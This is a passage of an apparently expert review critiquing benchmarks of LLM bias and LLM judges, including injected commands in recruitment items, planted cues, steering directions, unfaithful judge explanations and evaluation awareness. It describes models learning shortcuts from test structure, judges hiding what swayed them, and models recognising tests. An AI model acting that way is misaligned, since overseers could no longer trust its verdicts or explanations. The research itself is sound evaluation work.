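Fine-tuning gives a model the chance to learn the rule that it lacked in the main experiment. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen-14B and a 14B model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using 50 of the 200 recruitment items and keeping the other 150 for testing. The models learned to imitate reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which explained why the gold candidate was better qualified and, for items with a cue, also argued against the planted claim.

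| Accuracy in recruitment, clean → injected (%) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-14B, authority | 71.33 → 68.00 | 78.00 → 76.00 |
| Qwen-14B, brand | 78.67 → 82.00 | 83.33 → 82.00 |
| Qwen-14B, stray remarks | 56.00 → 46.67 | 66.67 → 61.33 |
| Qwen-14B, commands | 62.00 → 59.33 | 63.33 → 74.00 |
| DeepSeek-14B, authority | 81.33 → 68.67 | 82.00 → 76.67 |
| DeepSeek-14B, brand | 79.33 → 76.67 | 82.67 → 82.67 |
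| DeepSeek-14B, stray remarks | 73.33 → 60.00 | 76.67 → 60.00 |
| DeepSeek-14B, commands | 66.67 → 61.33 | 62.00 → 68.67 |

If training had only taught the models to ignore commands, their accuracy with commands should have risen to match their accuracy on clean items. Instead, Qwen-14B scored 10.67 points higher with commands than without them, and DeepSeek-14B 6.67 points higher. In that comparison, training barely improved Qwen-14B's accuracy on the clean items and lowered DeepSeek-14B's.

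For Qwen-14B, commands changed 61 of the 150 choices before training and 55 afterwards. These changes reduced the number of right answers by four before training but increased it by 16 afterwards. This is what we would expect if the model had learned to treat a command as a sign of a wrong candidate.

This is easy to learn because the same generator produced the training and test items. If half of the 50 training items each contained one of the six fixed commands, drawn at random, the chance that a particular command never appeared in training would be (5/6)^25, or about 1 percent. Tang and colleagues kept the training and test items separate, which prevents a model from memorising the answer to a test item but not from learning the phrases or where they go.

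The rest of the table supports a more favourable reading. Clean accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons, which a rule about planted text can't explain because clean items contain none. The models probably learned to compare education, skills and experience more carefully. With the other three types of cue, neither model scored higher after injection than on clean items, so neither had learned to eliminate every marked option. The result for commands is also imprecise. If all the changed choices had moved between right and wrong answers, Qwen-14B's net gain of 16 would be about two standard errors, and DeepSeek-14B's gain of ten would be little more than one.

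### Controls that would decide the matter

The most informative control would be to put the same cue on the gold option, because this would distinguish several kinds of behaviour that look alike when the cue is always on a distractor.

| Effect of the cue on the model | Accuracy with cue on a distractor | Accuracy with cue on the gold option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attracts it | Falls | Rises |
| Repels it | Rises | Falls |
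| Confuses it | Falls | Falls |
| Prompts a more careful comparison | Rises | Rises |
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged |

BiasRecBench covers only the middle column. If Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell sharply when the command was in the gold candidate's résumé, that would be strong evidence that the model avoids candidates whose résumés contain the command. If accuracy stayed near 94.5 percent, elimination could not be the explanation.

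The more options a list has, the less often the cue should fall on the gold option. If the cue marked the gold option half the time in a list of five, it would create a new shortcut, because always picking the marked option would be right 50 percent of the time instead of 20. Drawing the marked option at random from all five avoids this. It also makes the gold option and its closest rival equally likely to receive the cue, so the cue doesn't help a model that has narrowed the choice to those two.

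This control would also change how one judges a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues found that the expert's note changed 18 percent of right verdicts to wrong ones and corrected 30 percent of wrong verdicts. An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the first figure to 5 percent, but it also cut the second to 12 percent. If the note had always favoured the wrong verdict, as BiasRecBench's cues do, the instruction would have looked like a pure improvement. The warning prompt and the fine-tuning in BiasRecBench may have a similar hidden drawback.

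Each type of cue should also come in a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a claim that experts recommend a product and a claim that they advise against it. A model that follows the claims should choose the product more often with the first and less often with the second, while a model that avoids any option with added text should choose it less often with both. Both versions need testing because the effect of one can't be inferred from the other. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues found that false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of their five datasets, and fewer on the fifth.

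Placebo phrases would show how much of an effect comes from simply adding text. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used this control on judges that compared two summaries. It left the summaries unchanged and showed them with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or official-looking badges that carried no information. Both the labels and the badges influenced the judges, so even a cue without content can have an effect. BiasRecBench's stray remarks are its closest equivalent to a placebo, but remarks about charity work or solar power may make a candidate more likeable. They also had a large effect. In recruitment, DeepSeek-R1 lost 29.0 points to them and only 5.5 to authority claims. Without a neutral phrase for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 5.5-point loss came from the authority.

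Training the models on some families of phrases and testing them on others could show what fine-tuning taught them. For example, the training items might contain commands and authority claims, while the test items contain popularity claims written by someone who had not seen the training phrases. If the gain disappeared, the models had learned to recognise particular phrases. If accuracy with the new cues exceeded clean accuracy, they had learned a broader rule about added claims. Moving the new cues to the gold option would show whether that rule lowered their accuracy.

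The last missing control is a partial-input test, in which a classifier is given only the added phrases and predicts whether the option is right. On the present items, it would score perfectly by always predicting "wrong". The test would become useful once the cue's position was random, because the wording might still indicate which options are right. A second LLM that adds an endorsement to a description also reads that description, and may praise a strong product in different terms from a weak one. A classifier that still beat chance would reveal this difference.

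Newer benchmarks may still have this placement problem. To test LLM judges, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to add features such as invented academic citations to the wrong answers and to rewrite the right ones in a casual, hesitant or unformatted style. A judge could therefore find the right answer without knowing the subject, either by rejecting the answer with the impressive references or by choosing the one with the plainer style.

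## JudgeBiasBench: when the planted feature always sits on the same side

JudgeBiasBench, a larger benchmark of LLM judges, also plants its cues on one side. But *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced it, gives enough figures to track both the verdicts that turned wrong when a cue appeared and those that turned right. The benchmark has 4,504 items covering 12 types of bias. It was built from HelpSteer3, a collection of requests with two answers each and a human label for the better one.

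### How the pairs come about

For seven of the bias types, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrites both answers. Suppose the better answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 and the worse one says the opposite. To test for authority bias, the model removes any citations from the better answer and adds one to the worse, such as an invented book on the ordering of numbers, while changing as little else as possible. The other six types involve length, attractive formatting, a confident tone, flattery of the user, emotional language and specific-looking detail.

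Three bias types do not change the wording of either answer. For bandwagon bias, the prompt includes a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. For "superficial reflection", the better answer comes first, followed by the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" and then the worse answer, which makes the worse answer look like a considered correction. For position bias, the better answer comes first in the original item and second in the altered one. For the last two types, which concern identity, the better answer opens with a statement such as "I am a woman".

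Each type started with 500 pairs. For the seven rewritten types and the two identity types, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, then compared the answers in each altered pair. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it still preferred the answer people had preferred. This removed about a third, leaving 3,004 of 4,500. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the surviving rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

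For every type, a simple rule finds the better answer without any assessment of quality.

| Type of bias | Items | Rule that finds the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven rewritten features | 2,380 | Choose the plainer answer |
| Bandwagon | 500 | Choose the answer that the majority supposedly rejects |
| Superficial reflection | 500 | Choose the first answer |
| Position | 500 | Choose the second answer |
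| Gender and race | 624 | Choose the answer with the identity statement |

The first rule scores perfectly on pairs where the rewriting worked. The students found that it had worked in 95 of their 100 pairs. The rule doesn't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that avoided every answer with something added would get all 624 identity items wrong. JudgeBiasBench is therefore better protected against this shortcut than BiasRecBench, where the cue is always on a wrong option.

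The identity items have a different weakness. A judge that rejects an answer because it begins "I am a woman" may be biased against women, or it may be penalizing a remark that is irrelevant in a reply about decimals. OpenAI's o4-mini reversed only 5.6 percent of its correct verdicts when the worse answer gained a citation, but 18.9 percent when the better answer gained a statement of gender and 25.5 percent when it gained one of race. The benchmark has no neutral opening, such as "I am left-handed", to show how much of this effect came from the identity.

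The fixed order in the reflection items also makes some judges look better than they are. The small Qwen3-8B was right on 66.4 percent of the unaltered bandwagon pairs but 87.0 percent of the unaltered reflection pairs, probably because it tends to pick the first answer. Inserting the "wait" phrase reversed only 7.1 percent of its correct verdicts, the lowest rate among the 12 bias types, whereas moving the better answer to second place reversed 45.8 percent.

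### Verdicts that turn wrong and verdicts that turn right

These percentages are bias sensitivity rates. To calculate one, Zhou and colleagues show the judge each pair before and after the alteration:

bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

The measure includes only verdicts that started out right, which is meant to separate bias from inability to judge. It therefore omits verdicts that went from wrong to right, which the paper reports separately. The last two columns below follow from the paper's counts.

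| Judge | Bias sensitivity rate (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) | Share of wrong verdicts that turned right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.2 | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.8 | 444 | 222 | −4.9 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 12.3 | 476 | 273 | −4.5 | 37 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4 | 437 | 340 | −2.2 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2 | 384 | 291 | −2.1 | 40 |

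All five judges are several generations old by December 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo was clearly swayed, since nine verdicts turned wrong for each one that turned right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost as many verdicts turned right as turned wrong, leaving a net loss of only 93 right verdicts in 4,504 items. That loss is too large to be chance, so the cues did some harm, but far less than if they had overturned one right verdict in ten, which is how its bias sensitivity rate of 10.2 percent could be read.

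Of Claude's 727 wrong verdicts, 291 turned right after the alterations, even though nearly every alteration was meant to favour the worse answer. Random inconsistency could explain this, but only if it was uneven across items. If Claude had changed each verdict with the same probability of 10.2 percent, only about 74 of the wrong verdicts would have turned right.

Inconsistency on close pairs fits much better. When a judge can hardly separate two answers, its verdict is like a coin toss, so a quarter of these verdicts change from right to wrong the second time and another quarter change from wrong to right. This is regression to the mean, because a group of verdicts selected for having been right can only get worse. On this account, chance produced about 291 changes in each direction, and the cues produced the remaining 93 changes from right to wrong, which is 2.5 percent of the verdicts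 that started out right. This would require about 1,160 pairs, a quarter of the benchmark, to be coin tosses.

Asking the judge about the same unaltered pair twice would test this explanation. Zhou and colleagues report no such repetition, but CALM, a forerunner from 2024, included one. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used CALM to test six judges for 12 biases. On pairs from preference data, the judges changed between 7.5 and 14.4 percent of their verdicts when the pair was repeated unaltered. GPT-4 Turbo changed 14.4 percent of its verdicts on repetition and 15.4 percent when one answer gained a fake citation, so the citation had almost no effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the corresponding figures were 9.4 and 33.8 percent. The coin-toss account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet requires about 13 percent of verdicts to change by chance, which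 is within CALM's range, although CALM used a sampling setting that makes answers vary.

The filter may also have contributed, because Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the altered pairs, not the originals. A pair was more likely to stay in if rewriting made the better answer easier to recognise than if it made it harder. This selection favours changes from wrong to right, particularly for judges that resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro.

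The remaining possibility is that judges count the planted feature against the answer, as someone following the "plainer answer" rule would. We can't tell from the published totals, but two of Claude's results suggest it. Only 1.7 percent of its right verdicts turned wrong when the worse answer gained specific detail, and 3.1 percent when it gained a citation. Both figures are well below the inconsistency that CALM found when judgments were repeated. The additions therefore seem to have made the right answer easier to find, either because Claude distrusted them or because a wrong answer with more figures in it offers more chances to spot an error.

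### The same feature on the better answer

Moving the feature to the better answer would distinguish these explanations, and Ye and colleagues did this for emotional language. They had a model rewrite one answer in each pair in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, first the better answer and then the worse. On their factual questions, the two judges below gave the same verdict at least 99.8 percent of the time when neither answer was rewritten.

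| Verdicts that stayed the same (%) | Emotion in the worse answer | Emotion in the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cheerful | 97.6 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, angry | 97.3 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o, cheerful | 97.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o, angry | 98.7 | 24.3 |

Both judges are strongly affected by emotion because they dislike emotional answers. They would look almost immune on a benchmark that, like JudgeBiasBench, puts emotion only in the worse answer, since their dislike would push them toward the correct choice. An angry reply may deserve a lower mark for rudeness, but it is harder to justify marking down a cheerful one.

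The same feature can also sway different judges in opposite directions. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared short answers with versions nearly three times as long that added no new facts, so neither deserved to win. Its score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, and ranges from −1 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, whereas GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. A test that lengthened only the worse answers would reveal Llama's and Gemini's bias but make Claude look better than it is, because Claude slightly preferred shorter answers. In 25 other pairs, the longer answer really was more complete, and all five judges in the study chose it at least 88 percent of the time.

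When both answers in a pair are equally good, their order can't reveal a correct answer, but it can still make the results misleading. In Soumik's original set, the answer with headings and bullet points always came first, so a judge that preferred formatting would have looked the same as one that preferred the first answer. He added mirrored pairs to separate the two preferences. The longer answer also came first in 34 of 50 pairs, and an analysis that conflated position with length had suggested that all five judges preferred concise answers. The paper still lists that claim among its main results, although the corrected scores contradict it for three of the five.

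### Training judges on planted features

Zhou and colleagues also used their list of biases to train judges. They took ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and had GPT-4o write additional worse answers, each with subtle errors and one of the features. GPT-4o then checked whether the original better answer was still better, and 11.9 percent of the new items failed. In one failed item, an answer to "I want to argue with you" was supposed to gain only attractive formatting but had become a useful guide to debating.

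They trained two kinds of judge. One reasons in writing and names the better answer, and was rewarded when its verdict matched the label. The other, a reward model, gives each answer a number and was trained to score the better answer above all the worse ones. Reward models score one answer at a time, so the bandwagon, reflection and position items don't apply to them.

| Accuracy, original → altered pairs (%) | Ordinary training | Bias-aware training |
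| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | 73.1 → 64.9 | 72.1 → 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 77.0 → 56.9 | 75.5 → 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 79.8 → 60.0 | 77.2 → 83.7 |

The bias sensitivity rate fell sharply in all three cases, including from 31.2 to 9.3 percent for the Llama reward model. But these judges did five to six and a half points better with the planted features than without them. BiasRecBench's fine-tuned models showed the same pattern when a command was present.

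Chance can't explain this. Going by the rounded percentages, the Llama reward model misjudged about 685 of the 3,004 original pairs, and about 410 of those verdicts, or 60 percent, became correct after the alteration. Even if every mistake had been a coin toss, only about half would have become correct. The filter may account for some of the excess, but the most natural explanation is that the model had learned to mark answers down for these features.

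Results on the 624 identity items could show whether a trained judge had learned to penalise whatever GPT-4o added. GPT-4o put the identity cues in worse answers in the training data, but in the benchmark they are in better ones. A judge that had learned this pattern should therefore have become less accurate on the identity items while improving on the rest. Zhou and colleagues report only totals for the trained judges, so readers cannot check for this split.

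The benchmark and the training data take their pairs from different collections, and different models rewrote them, so memorised phrases are unlikely to explain the gains. But both sets use the same list of 12 biases, and for ten of these the cue favours the worse answer in both sets.

Four benchmarks by other researchers provide more independent tests. The Qwen judge that gives written verdicts did worse on all four, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, than it did after the same training without the special data. By the same comparison, the two reward models did slightly better on three benchmarks but lost 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one. RM-Bench, which varies style as well as correctness, comes closest to testing whether a judge now penalises good answers for looking polished. The reward models gained 1.5 and 2.8 points there, which is some evidence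 that they had learned more than a rule about planted features. Adding more of the special data lowered performance further. When it equalled the ordinary data in quantity, the written-verdict judge's agreement with the labels of RMB, another of the four, fell from 61.6 to 53.2 percent.

### Asking the judge to correct itself

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, from October 2026, tests two ways to do the same without training. One method warns the judge about a particular bias before it decides. In the other, called self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for bias and decides again. The test covers seven biases with 500 items each and uses more recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6.

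Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, but for authority claims, where the judges did worst, the warning worked better.

| Accuracy with authority claims (%) | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

The warning tells the judge to disregard citations and adds that a casual answer without any may still be correct. This matches the pattern in the test set, where the wrong answers have the citations and the right ones have the casual style. As with the warning in BiasRecBench, no item tests whether the judge still credits a citation that deserves it. Self-debiasing never changed one of Claude's right verdicts on authority claims to a wrong one, but this is weak reassurance without such items. The paper also doesn't report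 accuracy on the items before the features were added, which rules out the comparison that was revealing for the trained judges.

Two other results are more reassuring. Four of the seven test sets come from earlier work by other researchers, and the one for position bias has no planted feature, because it measures only whether the judge gives the same verdict when the answers swap places. Self-debiasing raised this consistency from 87.4 to 91.8 percent for Claude and from 83.7 to 87.8 percent for Gemma, but slightly lowered it for gpt-oss-120b. Some of the gains also remained when the instruction named no bias and asked only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. With that instruction, Claude's accuracy rose from 86.4 to 90.2 percent on emotional language but only from 78.8 to 80.8 percent on authority claims.

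The paper's comparison with a trained critic illustrates the risk of learning particular patterns. The critic, an eight-billion-parameter model, was trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the three it had not seen in training, its advice made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases.

### Searching for biases automatically

All these benchmarks depend on somebody listing the biases first. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, let models extend the list. Their procedure starts with seven known biases and repeats a cycle up to four times:

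1. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of the known biases.
2. The judge under test picks an answer and explains its choice. Where it was wrong, it must elaborate on its mistaken reasoning.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they seem to reveal and merges duplicates.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

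The search found 48 biases in the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 14 in Qwen3-8B. The rewritten answers raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 points across seven judges. The biases include a preference for novelty and a preference for answers that match a source word for word, neither of which is in JudgeBiasBench. This variety helps because a judge can't learn to spot a short list of phrases when the planted features keep changing.

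The number of biases overstates their variety. Qwen3-8B's list contains both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as separate entries for length, elaboration, explanation and information. The threshold for listing a bias is also very low, since "moral licensing" qualified by raising the error rate from 36.7 to 37.1 percent, although the error rate without any alteration varied by as much between cycles.

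Much of the effect may come from length. On RewardBench, another set of answer pairs, rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9 to 46.4 percent. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9 percent. They take the remaining increase as evidence of an effect beyond length. Cutting the text may also have removed some of the planted features, so it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from length.

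Training on the discovered biases gave modest gains on unaltered answers. Lai and colleagues rewrote the worse answers in a set of training pairs and tested the resulting judges on RewardBench. Mistral 7B made errors on 14.3 percent of pairs before training, 20.6 percent after training on the original pairs and 13.3 percent after training on the rewritten ones. The search for biases had also used RewardBench, so this test is not fully independent.

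The same procedure produced a new benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. Lai and colleagues made ten variants of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, using biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They showed all 6,200 variants to Qwen3-32B in both orders and kept the 1,341 that it got wrong both times. Human reviewers then removed 163 in which the two answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178.

| Error rate (%) | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro |
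| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 |

These increases combine the effect of the planted features with the effect of selecting hard items. If Qwen3-32B had already been wrong in both orders on 134 of the 620 original pairs, and the rewriting had changed nothing, all ten variants of each of those pairs would have passed the filter. That would give 1,340 items, almost exactly the number that did pass. Other judges would then have done badly on the new benchmark because the same questions are hard for them too. The rewriting probably did have some effect, as it did on the seven smaller judges, but measuring it would require applying the same filter to the original pairs.

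Such a filter also keeps faulty items, because a judge that correctly prefers a mislabelled answer counts as wrong. In a sample of unfiltered rewrites, 8.5 percent of the pairs had two equivalent answers. The reviewers found that 12.2 percent of the pairs that passed the filter did.

JudgeBiasBench keeps pairs that a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets right, so it favours judges that resemble that model as much as JudgeBench-Pro penalises those that resemble Qwen3-32B. Neither filter changes which answer carries the planted feature. JudgeBench-Pro may even have added a clue, because the same model wrote both answers in each original pair and the rewriting changed only the wrong one. A judge that could recognise the rewritten answer by its style would get all 1,178 items right.

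## How judges register planted phrases

A judge can vote against an altered answer only if the alteration changes the model's internal state. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by recording the internal states of LLM judges as they read answers with and without planted phrases. These judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10, so, unlike in JudgeBiasBench, there is no gold option that a phrase could reveal.

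### The same answer with different notes

The researchers took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, 4,500 in all, and collected answers from six models. They altered each answer in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. Four of the seven cues add a fixed marker and leave the answer itself unchanged:

- A popularity note gives the share of earlier reviewers who rated the answer highly, such as 96 or 19 percent.
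- An identity note names the author as, for example, an LGBTQ+ advocate or a known extremist.
- A revision note calls the answer "professionally refined" or raw AI output that nobody has reviewed.
- A source label puts "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer.

For the other three, an LLM changes the answer's length or tone, or inserts citations. The unfavourable version of the citation cue inserts "citation needed" instead.

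The table shows how each cue changed the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the unaltered answers 5.84.

| Change in score (points) | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity note | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Identity note | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations (authority) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Revision note | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Source label | +0.01 | −0.38 |
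| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges in the study, with drops ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. All seven models are out of date as of December 2026.

Llama gave lower scores even when the note said that nearly all reviewers had liked the answer. It may mark down any answer with a reviewer note attached. If the effects of the note's presence and its message add up, its presence lowers the score by about 1.0 point and its message raises or lowers it by about 0.55. A neutral note, such as one saying that 12 people had read the answer, would test this, but the study didn't include one. Llama doesn't mark down every addition, since the favourable revision note raised its scores.

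The judges may also have been given the answer without the question. The paper's formal description puts both in the prompt, but the prompts it prints have a slot only for the answer. Without the question, a judge can hardly check whether "(B)" is right, so other reviewers' opinions are more useful than they would normally be.

### Would people mark the answers down too?

As with BiasRecBench's endorsements, a lower score is a bias only if the note should not affect it. Xu and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to compare original answers with marked ones, using 250 pairs for each of four cues: popularity, authority, identity and revision. Three students rated each pair on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. The researchers had decided beforehand to count an average within 0.3 of 3 as equivalent, and they tested for equivalence directly, which is stronger evidence than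 failing to find a difference. The averages for overall quality were between 2.96 and 2.99, and those for accuracy, logic and completeness were also well within the margin.

This is good evidence that the notes didn't change how good the answers looked to people, so the judge's losses of 0.57 to 1.56 points need another explanation. But the students had the advantage of seeing both versions, so they could tell that the content was the same, whereas the judge had to score a single answer with the note attached.

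People who see only one version can be easy to sway. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Each person saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels. Comments containing a logical fallacy averaged 3.35 when the label named a human author and 2.40 without a label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments about equally whatever the label. People who saw only the marked answers might also have given them lower scores. That would weaken the claim that the judges overreact compared with people, though it wouldn't make the lower scores correct.

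### Finding a direction and moving along it

As an LLM reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each list, so one can picture the list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An activation direction is an arrow in that space. Xu and colleagues found one for each cue and tested its effect as follows:

1. They ran the judge on an answer with and without the cue and recorded the activations just before it gave a score.
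2. They subtracted the clean activations from the marked ones, which gave an arrow from the clean point to the marked point.
3. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points and combined their arrows into one typical direction. As an alternative, they trained a classifier to separate clean from marked activations and used the direction that best separated them.
4. They ran the judge again, changed the activations at one layer, and let the later layers work as usual.

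The change in the last step is

new activations = old activations + α × direction

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes a clean answer towards the marked ones, and a negative α pushes a marked answer back. The next table shows how far the scores of clean answers moved for Llama 3.1 8B. The distance is the average gap in points between the old and new scores after sorting each set from lowest to highest.

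| Movement of scores (points) | The cue's own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popularity | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions of the same size moved the scores 6 to 11 times less, so disturbing the model by that amount isn't enough to explain the larger effect. Subtracting the direction from marked answers closed 52 to 62 percent of the gap to the original scores for the three cues tested, and 45 to 54 percent on pairs not used to find the direction.

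The random directions are a weak comparison, however, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to anything that affects the score. The cue directions came only from pairs with a large change in score, so they may partly represent giving a low score rather than the cue. When directions were swapped between cues, another cue's direction had less than half the effect of the cue's own, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. Each direction therefore seems to have a part specific to its cue and a part shared by several cues. Comparing these directions with the one that separates good unmarked answers from bad ones could show whether the shared part is a reaction to planted text or a general push towards low scores.

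### Registering a cue without acting on it

Xu and colleagues also trained detectors on the activations. One distinguished marked answers from clean ones with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen marked answer above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same type of detector did worse at predicting whether the judge would lower its score by at least one point, with an AUC of 0.84, because many cues leave a clear trace in the activations without changing the score.

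Recognising a template therefore doesn't mean acting on it. A recommender could register "The choice of award-winning chefs" on every wrong kettle and still choose by comparing the kettles. The detector's 0.97 also shows only that the activations contain information about the markers, not that the judge treats the phrase as planted. A simple word search of the text would find most of the markers, so it would be surprising if the activations held no trace of them.

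It is less clear whether the prediction of lower scores generalises. Xu and colleagues trained a simple detector on questions from six benchmarks and tested it on three others, which covered social reasoning, stereotypes and graduate-level science. It reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a detector that used only the text. With five other choices of unseen benchmarks, its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83. A more flexible detector did better on familiar benchmarks, at 0.90, but fell to 0.75 on the unseen ones.

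The simple detector clearly works on new subjects, but its training and testing used the same cue templates, and no type of cue was held out. Popularity notes lowered Llama's scores by 1.56 points on average and changes of tone by only 0.07, so a detector that only recognised the type of cue would beat guessing on any benchmark. Only a test with new cues could show that the detector has found something common to biased judgements. The comparison with the text detector is also unfair. The activation detector learned from labelled cases, while the text detector was GPT-4o-mini with a prompt and no examples, so it could not learn which notes lower this judge's scores. A text classifier trained on the same cases might close much of the gap.

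### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge's written explanation can omit a cue that influenced its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. For the explanatory pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42 percent when it was labelled 1950. Labelling one author as an expert and the other as unknown produced a difference of 18 points. The judges never mentioned a label in their explanations and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

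Preferring a newer answer to a factual question may be sensible, but a reader can't assess that reason if the judge doesn't give it. The prompt asked for the verdict before a brief reason, so these explanations were justifications written after the choice. *Context Over Content* (2026) covers reasoning written before the verdict. Its prompt mentioned consequences for the model under evaluation, such as retraining or shutdown. The verdicts shifted, yet none of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning texts mentioned those consequences.

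Some judges mention a cue in their explanations, but it can still affect their choices. In a follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date label in 46 percent of its explanations on factual questions and Qwen3-235B in 57 percent. Swapping the labels still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen did so 5 percent of the time, although their choices moved almost as much.

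Newer judges also show the opposite pattern, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes mentioned an answer's citations and still declared a tie. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes perceiving a cue from using it. Counting mentions in explanations can miss cues that affected the verdict and include others that had no effect.

### Typing errors that look like bias

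Verdicts can also change as if judges were responding to a cue's meaning when no such cue exists. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, used judges for a different task, deciding whether a text supports a stereotype. In one item, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge classifies a response as pointing to the first person, the second or neither. The researchers made 3,822 such items from 42 question templates and 91 pairs of names, then put typing errors into about 30 percent of the words.

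| Verdicts changed by typing errors | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Typing errors shifted Llama's verdicts almost entirely from neutral to biased. They turned 11 percent of its roughly 2,100 neutral verdicts on clean responses into findings of bias, but changed only 0.1 percent of its other verdicts to neutral. Ordinary inconsistency should not be so lopsided, and the open models ran without random sampling. Ryu and colleagues suggest that judging a response neutral requires the whole text, while a fragment such as a surviving name can be enough to point to one person. They didn't have people check that the noisy responses kept their meaning, and the typing errors also garbled some names, so part of the effect may come from Llama failing to match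 them to an option.

This is another reason to include placebo phrases in studies of planted cues, at least with weaker judges. GPT-5.4's changes went almost equally in both directions, so newer judges may be less prone to such one-way shifts.

### Recognising a test

A similar gap between registering and acting appears in research on whether models recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models, including Gemma 4 31B. In each model, activations in at least one layer separated test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model had recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would show one.

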